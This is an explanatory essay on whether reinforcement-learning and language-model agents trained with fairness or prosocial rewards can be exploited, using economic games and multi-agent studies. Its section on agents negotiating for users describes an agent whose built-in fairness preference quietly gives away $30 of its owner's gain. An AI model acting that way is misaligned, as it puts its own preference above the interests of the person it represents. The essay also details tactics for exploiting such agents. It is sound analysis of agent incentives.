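# Can strategic partners exploit AI agents trained to prefer fair outcomes?

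## Fairness rewards, the games that test them, and what counts as exploitation

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents learn how to choose by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The designer defines the reward, which usually counts only the agent's own results. Some designers add a term that lowers the reward when results are unequal, or one that raises it when other agents do well. Agents trained with such terms often share and hold back where ordinary learners take as much as they can. A partner who knows about the added term may be able to profit from it, and economists have studied a similar problem in bargaining between people since the early 1980s.

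### Why designers add the terms

Selfish learners do badly together in social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built such a dilemma as a small video game called Cleanup. Five agents earn one point for every apple they eat. Apples grow only while a nearby aquifer is fairly clean, but waste keeps building up in it and cleaning it earns no points. A selfish learner is rewarded at once for eating, while the benefit of cleaning comes later and goes mostly to whoever is among the trees. All five agents therefore learn to eat rather than clean, and the apples stop growing. Standard learners also failed in the paper's other game, Harvest, where a patch that the agents strip bare never grows back.

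Newer learning methods have not removed the problem. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested a game called Escape Room, where three of five agents must each give up a point at the same moment to open a door, and every agent standing at the door then gets ten points. Plain learners never pulled the lever and earned none of the 17 points possible per episode. Language models also learned to play greedily, even though they absorb a good deal of human manners from text. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on their own rewards in three two-player dilemmas, and all of them ended up with the payoffs of greedy play. In the simplest game, the models had cooperated more before training.

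One remedy is to change the reward. An agent's material payoff is what it earns in the game, such as money, points or apples. A fairness term lowers the agent's reward when material payoffs are unequal. A prosocial term rewards the agent for other agents' payoffs, whether or not they are equal. When Hughes and colleagues penalised all five Cleanup agents for earning more than the others, two of them took up cleaning permanently and the whole group collected more apples.

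### Four games

Apple orchards are hard to analyse, so much of the argument runs on four games that fit in a paragraph each.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest positive amount possible. But Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that people offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum on average, and that the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 percent.

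In the dictator game, one player divides the stakes and the other cannot refuse the split. The dictator has no need to give as a precaution against refusal, so the game helps to separate kindness from caution. Most people still give something, between 10 and 50 percent according to the laboratory evidence that Hughes and colleagues cite.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects), so two players who follow that reasoning get 1 point each instead of 3.

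The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have 10 points each, and every point a player puts into a common pot returns half a point to each of the four. The group gets back two points for each point contributed, but the contributor gets back only half a point. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. When players can't punish free riders, most learn to contribute little or nothing. Across experiments with 1,042 subjects, 73 percent contributed nothing in the final round. Cleanup is a public goods game set in a simulated world.

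### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

That count comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), who wanted one simple model to explain why the same people insist on fairness in some games and ignore it in others. For two players, they score an outcome like this:

U = own payoff − α × max(partner's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

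U is the player's utility, which it tries to maximize. Alpha (α) sets the penalty for earning less than the partner, and beta (β) sets the penalty for earning more. At most one penalty applies, because a player cannot be both behind and ahead. Hughes and colleagues call these penalties envy and guilt, respectively, and the names have stuck, though in a machine each is only a number subtracted when calculating U.

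A player with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values that Fehr and Schmidt consider common among people, rejects an 8–2 split of 10 dollars in the ultimatum game if it is offered the 2. Accepting would put its partner ahead by 6, so U = 2 − 1 × 6 = −4, while refusing leaves both sides with nothing and U = 0. If the same player holds the 8, U = 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5, against 5 for an even split, so its guilt is too weak to make it share equally. With β = 0.6, the 8 is worth only 4.4, and the player prefers the even split. The switch comes at β = 0.5, where a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the partner.

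Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and they keep β below 1, since at 1 a player would throw away a dollar just to shrink its lead. They see no reason to cap α. At α = 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the partner's payoff by $1.25. Designers of agents can choose whatever values work, and Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which make an agent very envious with hardly any guilt. They also had to adapt the formula to games with many steps, by comparing running totals of recent payoffs. In every version only the amounts matter, whereas in a rival model by the economist Matthew Rabin, the intention behind an offer matters too.

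### Adding up everyone's payoffs instead

A designer who wants cooperation could instead reward the agent for the total that all players earn, which is the simplest prosocial term. An 8–2 split and an even split both total 10, so this agent has no preference between them. Refusing brings the total to 0, so it never refuses a split. The prisoner's dilemma shows the contrast with fairness more clearly. The table gives each outcome's score for an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6, and for an agent that adds up payoffs.

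| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Score with fairness term | Score with summed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent with the fairness term does best by cooperating with a cooperator (3 versus 2) and defecting against a defector (1 versus −5). The agent that sums payoffs does best by cooperating in both cases. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent close to the summing one in a repeated game with the same payoffs. It put a weight of 0.6 on its partner's payoff and 0.4 on its own, and its partner was purely selfish. The selfish agent defected while the other kept cooperating, so the selfish agent earned 5 points more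 per round.

A reward that sums everyone's payoffs also ignores who does the work. In Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent version of Cleanup, the most productive agents were benevolent ones, whose reward rose with the others' average payoff. They gathered 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. The best agents with a fairness term, which had to estimate the others' payoffs rather than observe them directly, gathered about 12 percent less and split both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly. Hughes and colleagues add two practical objections to rewarding the group total. The agent is rewarded for things it had no part in, which becomes a bigger problem as the group grows, and in real settings it may be unable to find out what the others earned.

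### What counts as exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weak defence, so taking advantage is not objectionable in itself. Researchers who test AI agents tend to need something they can count. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents, measures how often a player takes advantage of a cooperative move, for instance by defecting when the other side cooperates. This measure is easy to score but rather loose, because it would count random defection as exploitation and doesn't capture how much the other side lost.

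More precisely, a strategic partner is a player who cares only about its own material payoff and chooses its moves by predicting how the agent will respond. Exploitation occurs when the partner uses the agent's fairness or prosocial term to leave the agent with less material payoff than a stated benchmark. Both the strategic partner and the material loss are necessary, as the dictator game shows. Suppose the agent with β = 0.6 has ten dollars to divide. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to it, and giving half away is worth 5, so it gives away five dollars. The agent is generous but not exploited, because the recipient predicted nothing and had no way to influence the result.

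The benchmark also needs care, because two reasonable choices can give different results. One is what a selfish agent would earn in the same position if the partner kept its aims but could adapt its strategy. The other is an equal share of the two players' combined earnings. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the partner has learned that the agent will forgive an occasional defection, so it repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third. The agent averages 2 points a round and the partner about 3.7. Two selfish players who always defect would get 1 each, so the agent earns more than the selfish benchmark but well short of the equal share of about 2.8. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation, where both parties gain but the terms are unfair. They call exploitation harmful when the victim ends up worse off than before, and the nearest equivalent for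 a trained agent is earning less than the selfish benchmark.

Sometimes an agent fails on both counts. In Trust-and-Split, one of the games Piche and colleagues used, two players divide coins that are worth ten points each to one player and one point each to the other. At first, each player knows only what the coins are worth to itself, and the two exchange messages before making their claims. Two agents trained on their own rewards averaged 27.5 points each per round. Two agents trained on the sum of rewards averaged 49.9 each, by letting the coins go to whoever valued them more. When one of these cooperators met a selfish agent, it got 17.5 and the selfish agent got 50.6. The cooperator got 10 points less than two selfish agents each averaged together, and about 16.5 less than an equal share of the pair's total. The selfish agent earned barely more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator,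 so nearly all the points the cooperator lost by facing a selfish agent went to neither player.

Material payoff is easier to justify as the yardstick when an agent acts for a user than when it plays on its own account and its own reward is satisfied. Acting for users is becoming common. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a rapidly growing share of consumer purchases passing through AI agents, and for *Project Deal* Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace where its Claude models traded on behalf of employees. Suppose an agent with β = 0.6 is selling a bicycle for an owner who would accept 100 dollars, to a buyer who would pay up to 200. At a price of 180, the owner gains 80 and the buyer gains 20, which the agent scores at 44. At 150, both gain 50, which the agent scores at 50. If the buyer would have agreed to 180, the agent's preference for fairness has cost the owner 30 dollars,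 and the agent's higher reward does nothing to compensate the owner.

Agency law treats this as a matter of loyalty. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned a human agent's duties to a client into checks on negotiating models, and recorded a breach of loyalty whenever a deal was worse than the user's stated limit. The bicycle sale would pass that check, because 150 dollars is well above the owner's limit of 100. The missing 30 dollars would appear only in Liu's separate score for how much of the available gain the agent captured. Users may miss the loss too. Liu notes that in field pilots of agents trading for employees, model quality affected prices, but the employees did not notice. An owner who asked for a fair deal with the buyer has no grievance, but that choice belongs to the owner.

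There are roughly three views on how much a strategic partner can extract from agents trained to prefer fair outcomes. One is that these agents are easy targets, since a partner who can predict what they will give up can plan around it. Hughes and colleagues called their own guilt-driven agents "quite exploitable". Another is that fairness protects an agent, because a partner gains nothing by proposing lopsided deals that the agent will refuse. The third is that the risk depends on whether the agent keeps treating a partner fairly only if the partner acts fairly too.

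## The view that fair agents are predictable targets

A selfish agent gives up its apples or labour only in return for material payoff. Adding a fairness term gives a partner another way to influence the agent, because the agent's reward now also depends on the gap between their two payoffs, and the partner controls one of them. The partner can change the agent's behaviour by changing the gap or how it looks, sometimes without giving anything up. A trained agent also applies the same formula every time, and a partner with a copy can practise against it indefinitely.

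### How much a guilty dictator gives away

The dictator game shows how exact the partner's prediction can be. Suppose the agent holds S dollars, the partner holds nothing, and the agent gives away g. Until g reaches half of S, the agent stays ahead by S − 2g, and its Fehr–Schmidt score is

U = (S − g) − β(S − 2g) = (1 − β)S + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar the agent gives away costs it a dollar and narrows its lead by two, so U changes by 2β − 1. If β is below 1/2, this change is negative and the agent keeps everything. If β is above 1/2, it is positive and the agent gives away exactly half. Giving more would put the agent behind, so the envy term would replace the guilt term and each further dollar would change U by −(1 + 2α), which is always negative.

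The amount an agent gives jumps from nothing at β = 0.49 to half at β = 0.51. Any agent with β above 1/2 gives away half of whatever lead it sees, so a partner doesn't need to know the exact value of β, or anything about α.

The threshold depends on how much the partner gains and on the size of the group. If each dollar the agent gives up is worth m dollars to the partner, the agent gives once β exceeds 1/(1 + m). An agent with β = 0.3 would never share cash, but it would do a favour that costs it one dollar and is worth three to the partner. The threshold is higher in larger groups. If the agent is ahead of everyone in a group of five, giving one player a dollar reduces its lead over that player by two dollars and its lead over each of the other three by one. The formula averages these reductions over the four other players, so β has to exceed 4/5 before the agent gives.

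Agents trained to prefer fair outcomes do give at their own expense. Hughes and colleagues tested this in Dictate apples, a version of the dictator game in which two agents are in separate rooms and all the apples start in the left one. At any time, the left agent can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other room. Ordinary learners had no reason to press it. Agents with a guilt term pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only lower their material payoff. The agent on the right had no button, so it gained by luck. To exploit the left agent, it would have needed a move of its own.

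### Hiding and idling

Suppose the agent and its partner each hold 10 dollars, and the agent has β = 0.6. The partner hides 6 dollars and shows 4. The agent believes it is 6 dollars ahead and transfers half the difference. Each side now appears to have 7 dollars, but the partner actually has 13. The partner gains 50 cents for every dollar it hides, so if it hid all ten, it would finish with 15 dollars and the agent with 5.

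If the partner destroyed the 6 dollars instead, the agent would transfer the same amount and both would end up with 7. That would leave the agent no better off, but the partner would have given up 6 dollars to receive 3. A strategic partner will therefore pretend to have less money rather than destroy any.

The trick depends on the agent taking the display at face value. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that the partner is hiding the 6 dollars. If it is, the two are really level and any gift puts the agent behind. An agent that maximizes its expected score then gives only if

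q < (2β − 1) / (2(α + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1/16, so a suspicion of about 6 percent stops the gift altogether. Without the envy term, the limit would be 1/6. When the gift stops, a partner who really has only 4 dollars also gets nothing.

Most agents with fairness terms have not had to guard against deception about payoffs, because the simulator gives them everyone's rewards. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe a running total of every player's reward at every step. Mohamed and colleagues object that such a signal rarely exists outside simulation. Their agents instead learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they see others do. This estimates what the agent would have earned in the other's place, which works well if everyone values the same things. But if a partner gets more out of an outcome than the agent would, the agent underestimates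 the partner's reward, even when the partner hides nothing. Bargaining experiments in which only one side knows the stakes test whether partners use such an advantage.

A partner can exploit a fair agent by idling, even if every payoff is visible. Suppose each side can produce 10 dollars' worth of goods at an effort cost of 6, and the agent equalises output but ignores effort. If both work, each nets 4. If the partner idles, the agent produces 10 and gives away 5, so the partner nets 5 and the agent nets 5 − 6 = −1. A selfish agent with an idle partner would have kept its 10 and netted 4, so the fairness term costs the agent 5. The pair's total also falls, from 8 to 4.

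If the agent counted effort, it would compare its net 4 with the partner's 0 and hand over 2, so the partner would do better to work. But effort is often harder to observe than output. The partner also has to hide its idling until the agent has done its share. If the agent expects the idling and its own effort lowers its score, it scores −1 for working and sharing and 0 for doing nothing, so it stops working too and the partner gets nothing.

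Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make a related criticism of the apple-game agents. These agents compare rewards but ignore who did what to produce them, so they may treat a free rider and a cooperator alike if both earn the same. The proposed replacement estimates how much each player contributed to the current state and scales that player's reward accordingly. Agents trained this way earned 54 percent more in Cleanup and 39 percent more in Harvest than agents with the ordinary fairness term. The method isn't obviously a defence against shirkers, though. It increases an agent's penalty for being ahead when the other player has contributed less, because it is meant to get the group working rather than to penalise idling.

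### Facing a known defector

To hide or idle, a partner has to be somewhat discreet. But it can exploit an agent that maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs even after announcing its plans. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, such an agent cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect, so it earns 0 where a selfish agent would earn 1.

Putting less weight on the partner's payoff doesn't reliably fix this, because the agent stops cooperating with cooperators before it stops cooperating with defectors. Suppose the agent's score is its own payoff plus w times the partner's. Against a defector, cooperating scores 5w and defecting scores 1 + w, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 + 3w and defecting scores 5, so w has to exceed 2/3. An agent with w = 1/2 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. By cooperating,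 it loses 1 point and gives the partner 4 more if the partner defects, but loses 2 points and gives the partner 3 more if the partner cooperates. The weighted term favors cooperation most when the partner gains most from it, which in this game is when the partner defects.

The Fehr–Schmidt agent is much harder to fool. If the partner cooperates, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5 − 5β, so the agent cooperates if β is above 0.4. (This is the rule for favours with m = 1.5, since the agent gives up 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3.) If the partner is known to defect, cooperating scores −5α and defecting scores 1, so the agent defects whatever its α and β. A strategic partner always defects in a single round, and if the agent knows this, both get 1, the same as two selfish players would.

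The partner can still profit if the agent mistakes it for a cooperator. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the agent cooperates only if it thinks the chance that the partner will cooperate is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. With the same guilt and no envy, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A selfish agent would not cooperate at any probability. So the guilt term makes this exploitation possible, and the envy term limits it, as it did with the hidden dollars.

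A partner can therefore exploit a term that adds up payoffs, even openly, wherever the agent can help by giving up some of its own payoff. A partner can exploit a guilt term only when the agent is ahead, or believes that it is or soon will be. This covers an agent dividing money it already holds, one that has finished its share of the work, and one that expects cooperation and doesn't get it. An envy term makes the agent refuse deals that leave it too far behind. On its own, it doesn't lead the agent to give anything to a partner, but it can make the agent sacrifice much of its own payoff to punish others.

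### The apple games

For trained agents, the view that fairness makes an easy target goes back largely to one remark in the 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues. The running totals in that paper's version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula work as follows. At every step t, the program updates each player i's total, e:

e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Here r is what the player earns at that step. The decay factor γλ is the product of two numbers, the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards and a second setting that the designer chooses. It makes old earnings fade. In a group of N players, the agent's reward at each step is then

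u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

with both sums running over the other players j.

With running totals, the agent is penalised for a lead at every step until the lead fades. For an agent who stays ahead of everyone, one extra apple brings a total penalty of β/(1 − γλ), ignoring discounting. If γλ were 0.95, a β of just 0.05 would add up to a full point and cancel the apple's reward. A weight that would have no effect in the one-shot dictator game can therefore change behaviour in a long one. The fading also gives a partner another way to look poor. At the same decay rate, ten apples eaten sixty steps ago count as less than half an apple, so a partner could eat heavily early on and later pass for a player who has fallen behind.

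Both games had five learning agents, each of which saw only the 15 by 15 squares around it. In Cleanup, the river started out too dirty for any apples to grow. In Harvest, a bare spot had a 5 percent chance per step of growing an apple if three or more apples were nearby, and a 0.5 percent chance if only one was. Agents in both games could fire a beam that took 50 points from another player and 1 from the shooter.

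Guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, the guilt term raised the group's harvest with no need for fines. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, which grows apples for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. The envy term didn't help there, because fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it, because the signal varied with the exact arrangement of the apples. Envy brought a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined players while they were eating too fast, and they learned to hold back. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared in both games, which supports their explanation that the fairness term works as an early warning of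 damage that would otherwise show up much later.

Envious agents kept order by fining others, and every successful shot destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost "huge amounts of collective resource" to fines. Guilt avoided this waste, but in Cleanup it worked only if a large proportion of the group had the guilt term. Hughes and colleagues therefore concluded that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable".

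That inference is not very secure, because they didn't train a selfish agent to take advantage of guilty ones and measure what it gained. They found that cooperation required a group of guilty agents, which has at least two possible explanations. The guilty agents in a mixed group may go on cleaning while the selfish ones eat, which would be exploitation. Or they may stop cleaning. A guilty agent whose neighbours are all eating has less reward than they do, so its guilt term is zero and it has the same reason as any other agent to go and eat apples. The apples then run out, and nobody has gained at its expense. The prisoner's dilemma suggests the second explanation, because there too the agent stops cooperating once it expects its partner to defect.

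The paper's own theory suggests the same thing. The penalty for defecting grows with the number of cooperators the defector is out-earning, so guilt can sustain cooperation among players who already cooperate but is too weak to start it among players who don't. Cooperation that collapses when selfish players join is fragile, but fragility is a different defect from exploitability, and distinguishing the two requires testing the agents against a partner that tries to exploit them.

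### Agents that met an exploiter

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had already run such a test on agents that add up payoffs. Their paper, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used a game called Coins, in which each of two players has a colour and both collect coins of either colour. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two cooperators, trained on the sum of both rewards, left each other's coins alone and earned 68 points each, while two agents trained selfishly took every coin they could and earned 2 each. When a cooperator played a selfish agent, the cooperator finished with about −56 points and the selfish agent with about 109. The cooperators also did badly in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains one point and the opponent loses two.

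The selfish agents in those matches had learned against each other and were playing as they always did. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also fixed a cooperator's behaviour in Coins and trained a new selfish agent against it. The new agent learned that it could take all the coins.

Later benchmarks included this kind of encounter in their tests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) put trained agents among unfamiliar players in more than 80 scenarios. Agents trained to maximize the group's reward often coped less well with these players than agents trained on their own reward. The unfamiliar players were not looking for weaknesses, so this is evidence of brittleness more than of exploitation. The successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), has a Cleanup scenario in which three of the agents under test join four altruists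 who nearly always clean and rarely eat. According to the benchmark's notes, the agents under test should not waste time cleaning, because the altruists do it for them. The score counts only the apples eaten by the agents under test, so it rewards free-riding on the altruists.

The closest thing to a direct test of trained fairness is *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), in which six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A lone claimer gets all of it, while two or more claimers split what is left after a fraction c is wasted. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whichever agent has the least. Savcı trained teams with three published fairness methods, froze the teams, and trained a selfish newcomer against each one for 1,500 updates, with 512 games in parallel.

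The first method maximizes a welfare score that gives the most weight to the worst-off agent. Its team learned that everyone should yield and let the rule give the resource to the neediest, which is perfectly fair and wastes nothing. The newcomer claimed every time and took the entire resource, six times its fair share, at every level of waste that Savcı tried. The second method rewards each agent for a high team average and for staying close to that average. The newcomer usually did very well with this team too, averaging three to six times its fair share depending on c. The third method has agents learn selfishly first and fairly later. Its team ended up claiming every time, so the newcomer got no more than anyone else, but with c at 0.9 the constant clashes destroyed 90 percent of the resource.

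The yielding agents could have done better by contesting. If a poor agent contests a lone claimer, each of them gets (1 − c)/2, whereas the poor agent gets nothing by yielding. But no team had met a free rider in training, so the newcomer may have exploited only their inexperience, not their fairness. Savcı tested this by retraining all three methods against a growing collection of exploiters. The first method then held the trained newcomer to between 1.4 and 2.3 times its fair share, down from six. The third method ended up in the same range, which was a rise, but its team now wasted at most a tenth of the resource when no free rider was present. A simple script that claimed at every step, whatever the others did, still collected up to 4.8 times its fair share when contesting was very wasteful. Inexperience therefore explains much of the first method's problem, but not all of it. The script's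 success also counts somewhat against the idea that exploitation depends on prediction, because the script predicted nothing and did best.

None of Savcı's three methods uses the Fehr–Schmidt formula. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. It separates the components of a fair reward and tests each against a selfish learner. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player follows a simple rule based on the previous round, occasionally tries a slightly different rule, and keeps it if it serves the player's aims better.

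Two selfish learners settled on mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of runs. A learner that optimized only for the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected. A learner that optimized only for equality was not exploited, but both learners usually ended up with equally low payoffs. A learner that switched between the two aims, prioritizing equality whenever the payoffs diverged, led most selfish partners to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues also tried a learner that combined equality with its own payoff, roughly as the Fehr–Schmidt formula does. It fared about as well as a selfish learner would have. This matches the one-round arithmetic for an agent that defects on known defectors, but both payoffs were visible throughout, so the selfish partner could not pretend to be worse off than it was.

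## The view that fairness preferences protect their holder

A partner can exploit an agent's guilt when the agent is ahead or believes that it is. In bargaining, however, the partner often proposes the terms and the agent can only accept or refuse. A selfish agent may threaten to refuse a poor offer, but refusing would cost it money, so a partner who understands its reward ignores the threat. An envious agent gets more reward by refusing such an offer, and the partner has to allow for that. Economists call this a commitment. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank. A player whose preferences depart from its material interest can end up with a higher material payoff, because other players adjust to those preferences.

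### The smallest offer an envious agent accepts

Suppose the stakes are 1 and the partner offers the agent a share s of less than half. If the agent accepts, it ends up behind by 1 − 2s, so its Fehr–Schmidt score is

U = s − α(1 − 2s) = (1 + 2α)s − α

If it refuses, both sides get nothing and it scores 0. It therefore accepts only if s is at least

α / (1 + 2α)

The agent's acceptance threshold is the smallest share it will take rather than refuse the deal. With α = 1, the threshold is a third. If the stakes are ten dollars, a strategic partner has to offer this agent $3.34, but would offer a selfish one a cent.

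A small amount of envy provides most of the protection. Fehr and Schmidt point out that an envy weight (α) of 1/3 gives a threshold of 20 percent, meaning the agent rejects any smaller share, and that an α of 0.75 gives 30 percent. The α of 5 that Hughes and colleagues used in the apple games would give 45 percent, and no value of α raises the threshold to 50 percent. Guilt doesn't affect the threshold, because an agent that receives less than half is never ahead.

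A partner who knows α offers exactly the threshold, which gives the agent a score of 0, the same as no deal. The partner has therefore taken all the gains from the bargain, as measured by the agent's own formula. The agent still gets much more money than a selfish one would, but $1.67 less than an equal share.

A partner who has to guess α may offer more. Suppose half the agents it meets have α = 1 and the other half have α = 5. If it offers a third, only the first half accept, and it keeps an average of 33 percent of the stakes. If it offers 45 percent, everyone accepts and it keeps 55 percent. It therefore offers everyone 45 percent, and the agents with α = 1 get more than they would have settled for. (An agent could also create some uncertainty of its own by refusing at random.)

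If the other half are selfish instead, offering almost nothing succeeds half the time and earns the partner about 50 percent on average, while offering a third always succeeds and earns it 67 percent. So the selfish agents also get a third, without having to refuse anything. Offering a third remains the partner's better choice as long as more than a third of the agents are envious.

Fairness preferences don't protect an agent that can't stop the deal. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a version of the game in which one proposer makes the same offer to several responders, and chance picks one of those who accept. If another responder is going to accept, an agent that refuses only loses its chance of being picked, and the proposer still gets ahead of it. So there is always an equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing and everyone accepts, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

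Responders can do better if they all reject low offers, but this gets harder as their number grows. If they all have α = 1 and β = 0.6, the highest offer they can sustain is 33 percent with one responder, 29 percent with two and 15 percent with ten. If even one of several responders has no envy, that offer falls to zero. Fehr and Schmidt cite one small experiment with competing human responders. By the fifth and last round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing, and offers averaged 15 percent of the stakes. An agent selling something that many others also sell is in much the same position. Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets, because a worker who accepts a low wage can still respond by working less.

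### Guilt as a promise

Envy protects an agent by making its threats credible, and guilt can also help by making its promises credible. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, the partner might move first and the agent might see that move before responding. A selfish agent would defect whatever the partner did. The partner would know this and defect too, so both would get 1.

An agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6 does best, as before, by matching the partner's move. A strategic partner therefore cooperates, because it earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and both get 3. The agent passes up 2 points by not defecting in response, but still earns three times as much as a selfish agent would. An agent that maximizes the total payoff doesn't get this benefit, because it cooperates even with a partner that has defected.

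The partner may cooperate even if it is unsure whether the agent has a guilt term. If it believes the agent has one with probability p, it expects to earn 3p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 1/3. A selfish agent that the partner mistakes for one with a guilt term then defects and earns 5.

That makes promises more fragile than threats. An agent loses nothing when a threat works, because it never has to carry the threat out, but it loses 2 points every time it keeps a promise that worked. An agent that could fake the guilt would therefore earn more than one that had it.

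### How a taste for refusing could spread

If fairness preferences benefit their holder, they might spread without anyone designing them. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Each player makes the choices that best satisfy its preferences, but its material payoff determines whether those preferences become more common. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton put this in machine learning terms in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. The preferences are the inner objective, which the agent pursues, and material payoff is the outer objective, which determines the preferences that training keeps.

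McAvoy and colleagues describe two effects of a preference that other players can see. The direct effect is a loss, since the player no longer picks the move with the highest payoff. The indirect effect comes from how opponents respond, and it can be a gain. A very small departure from the highest-payoff move causes almost no loss, because payoff changes little near its maximum. The gain from the opponents' response can outweigh that loss, so a slightly unselfish preference can do better than a purely selfish one.

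That argument holds only if others can see a player's preferences. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, showed that a taste for refusing unfair offers can spread even if nobody can tell who has it. In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer either splits the money evenly or offers a very small amount, say 50 cents out of ten dollars. Selfish responders accept either offer. Vengeful ones refuse the 50 cents because they value revenge more than the money. Each player meets every other member of the group twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Proposers know how many vengeful players the group contains, but not who they are. As long as vengeful players are a clear minority, everyone offers 50 cents, including the vengeful players.

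In a group of ten with one vengeful member, eight of the other nine players accept a selfish player's offer, so it earns $8.44 on average as a proposer. As a responder it gets 50 cents, which makes its average over both roles $4.47. The vengeful player refuses the same offer and gets nothing as a responder. But when it proposes, all nine others accept, because it is the only player who would refuse. It earns $9.50 as a proposer and $4.75 on average over both roles, so vengefulness spreads. Once about half the group is vengeful, an even split becomes the more profitable offer and everyone makes it.

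The argument works if the group has fewer members than the stakes divided by the small offer, which in this case means fewer than 20. The whole population can be much larger if it consists of groups below this limit. Fair offers then prevail almost all the time in the long run. In larger groups, a fair state and a selfish one can each last.

Huck and Oechssler got the opposite result when evolution acted on fixed strategies instead of tastes. In a group where all offers are fair, players who would accept anything do as well as everyone else, because nobody makes them an unfair offer. Their numbers can grow by chance until unfair offers earn more than fair ones. Returning to fair offers is harder, because players who refuse low offers have to become common first, and then somebody has to start making fair offers by chance. Players who choose their offers rationally would start making fair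 offers once refusers were common.

However, the vengeful player succeeds only relative to its neighbours. If it had accepted the 50 cents each time, everyone in the group would have averaged $5. By refusing, it lost 25 cents a game and cost each of the others 53 cents, and evolution favours it because it lost less than they did. The owner of a bargaining agent would normally prefer to have the 25 cents. The fair state only returns everyone's average to $5, because all players take both roles and lose as proposers what they gain as responders. A player who is always the responder would gain from the fair state.

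### Strict responders and generous proposers

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled players with fixed roles of this kind. They asked whether AI agents do more for fairness by making fair offers or by insisting on them. The model has 100 simulated people who only propose and 100 who only respond. Proposers offer either 50 or 10 percent of the stakes, and responders demand at least 50 or at least 10 percent. From time to time, a simulated person may copy another player in the same role, who may be an AI agent, but the AI agents never change their own behaviour. A setting called selection intensity determines how strongly people favour copying higher earners.

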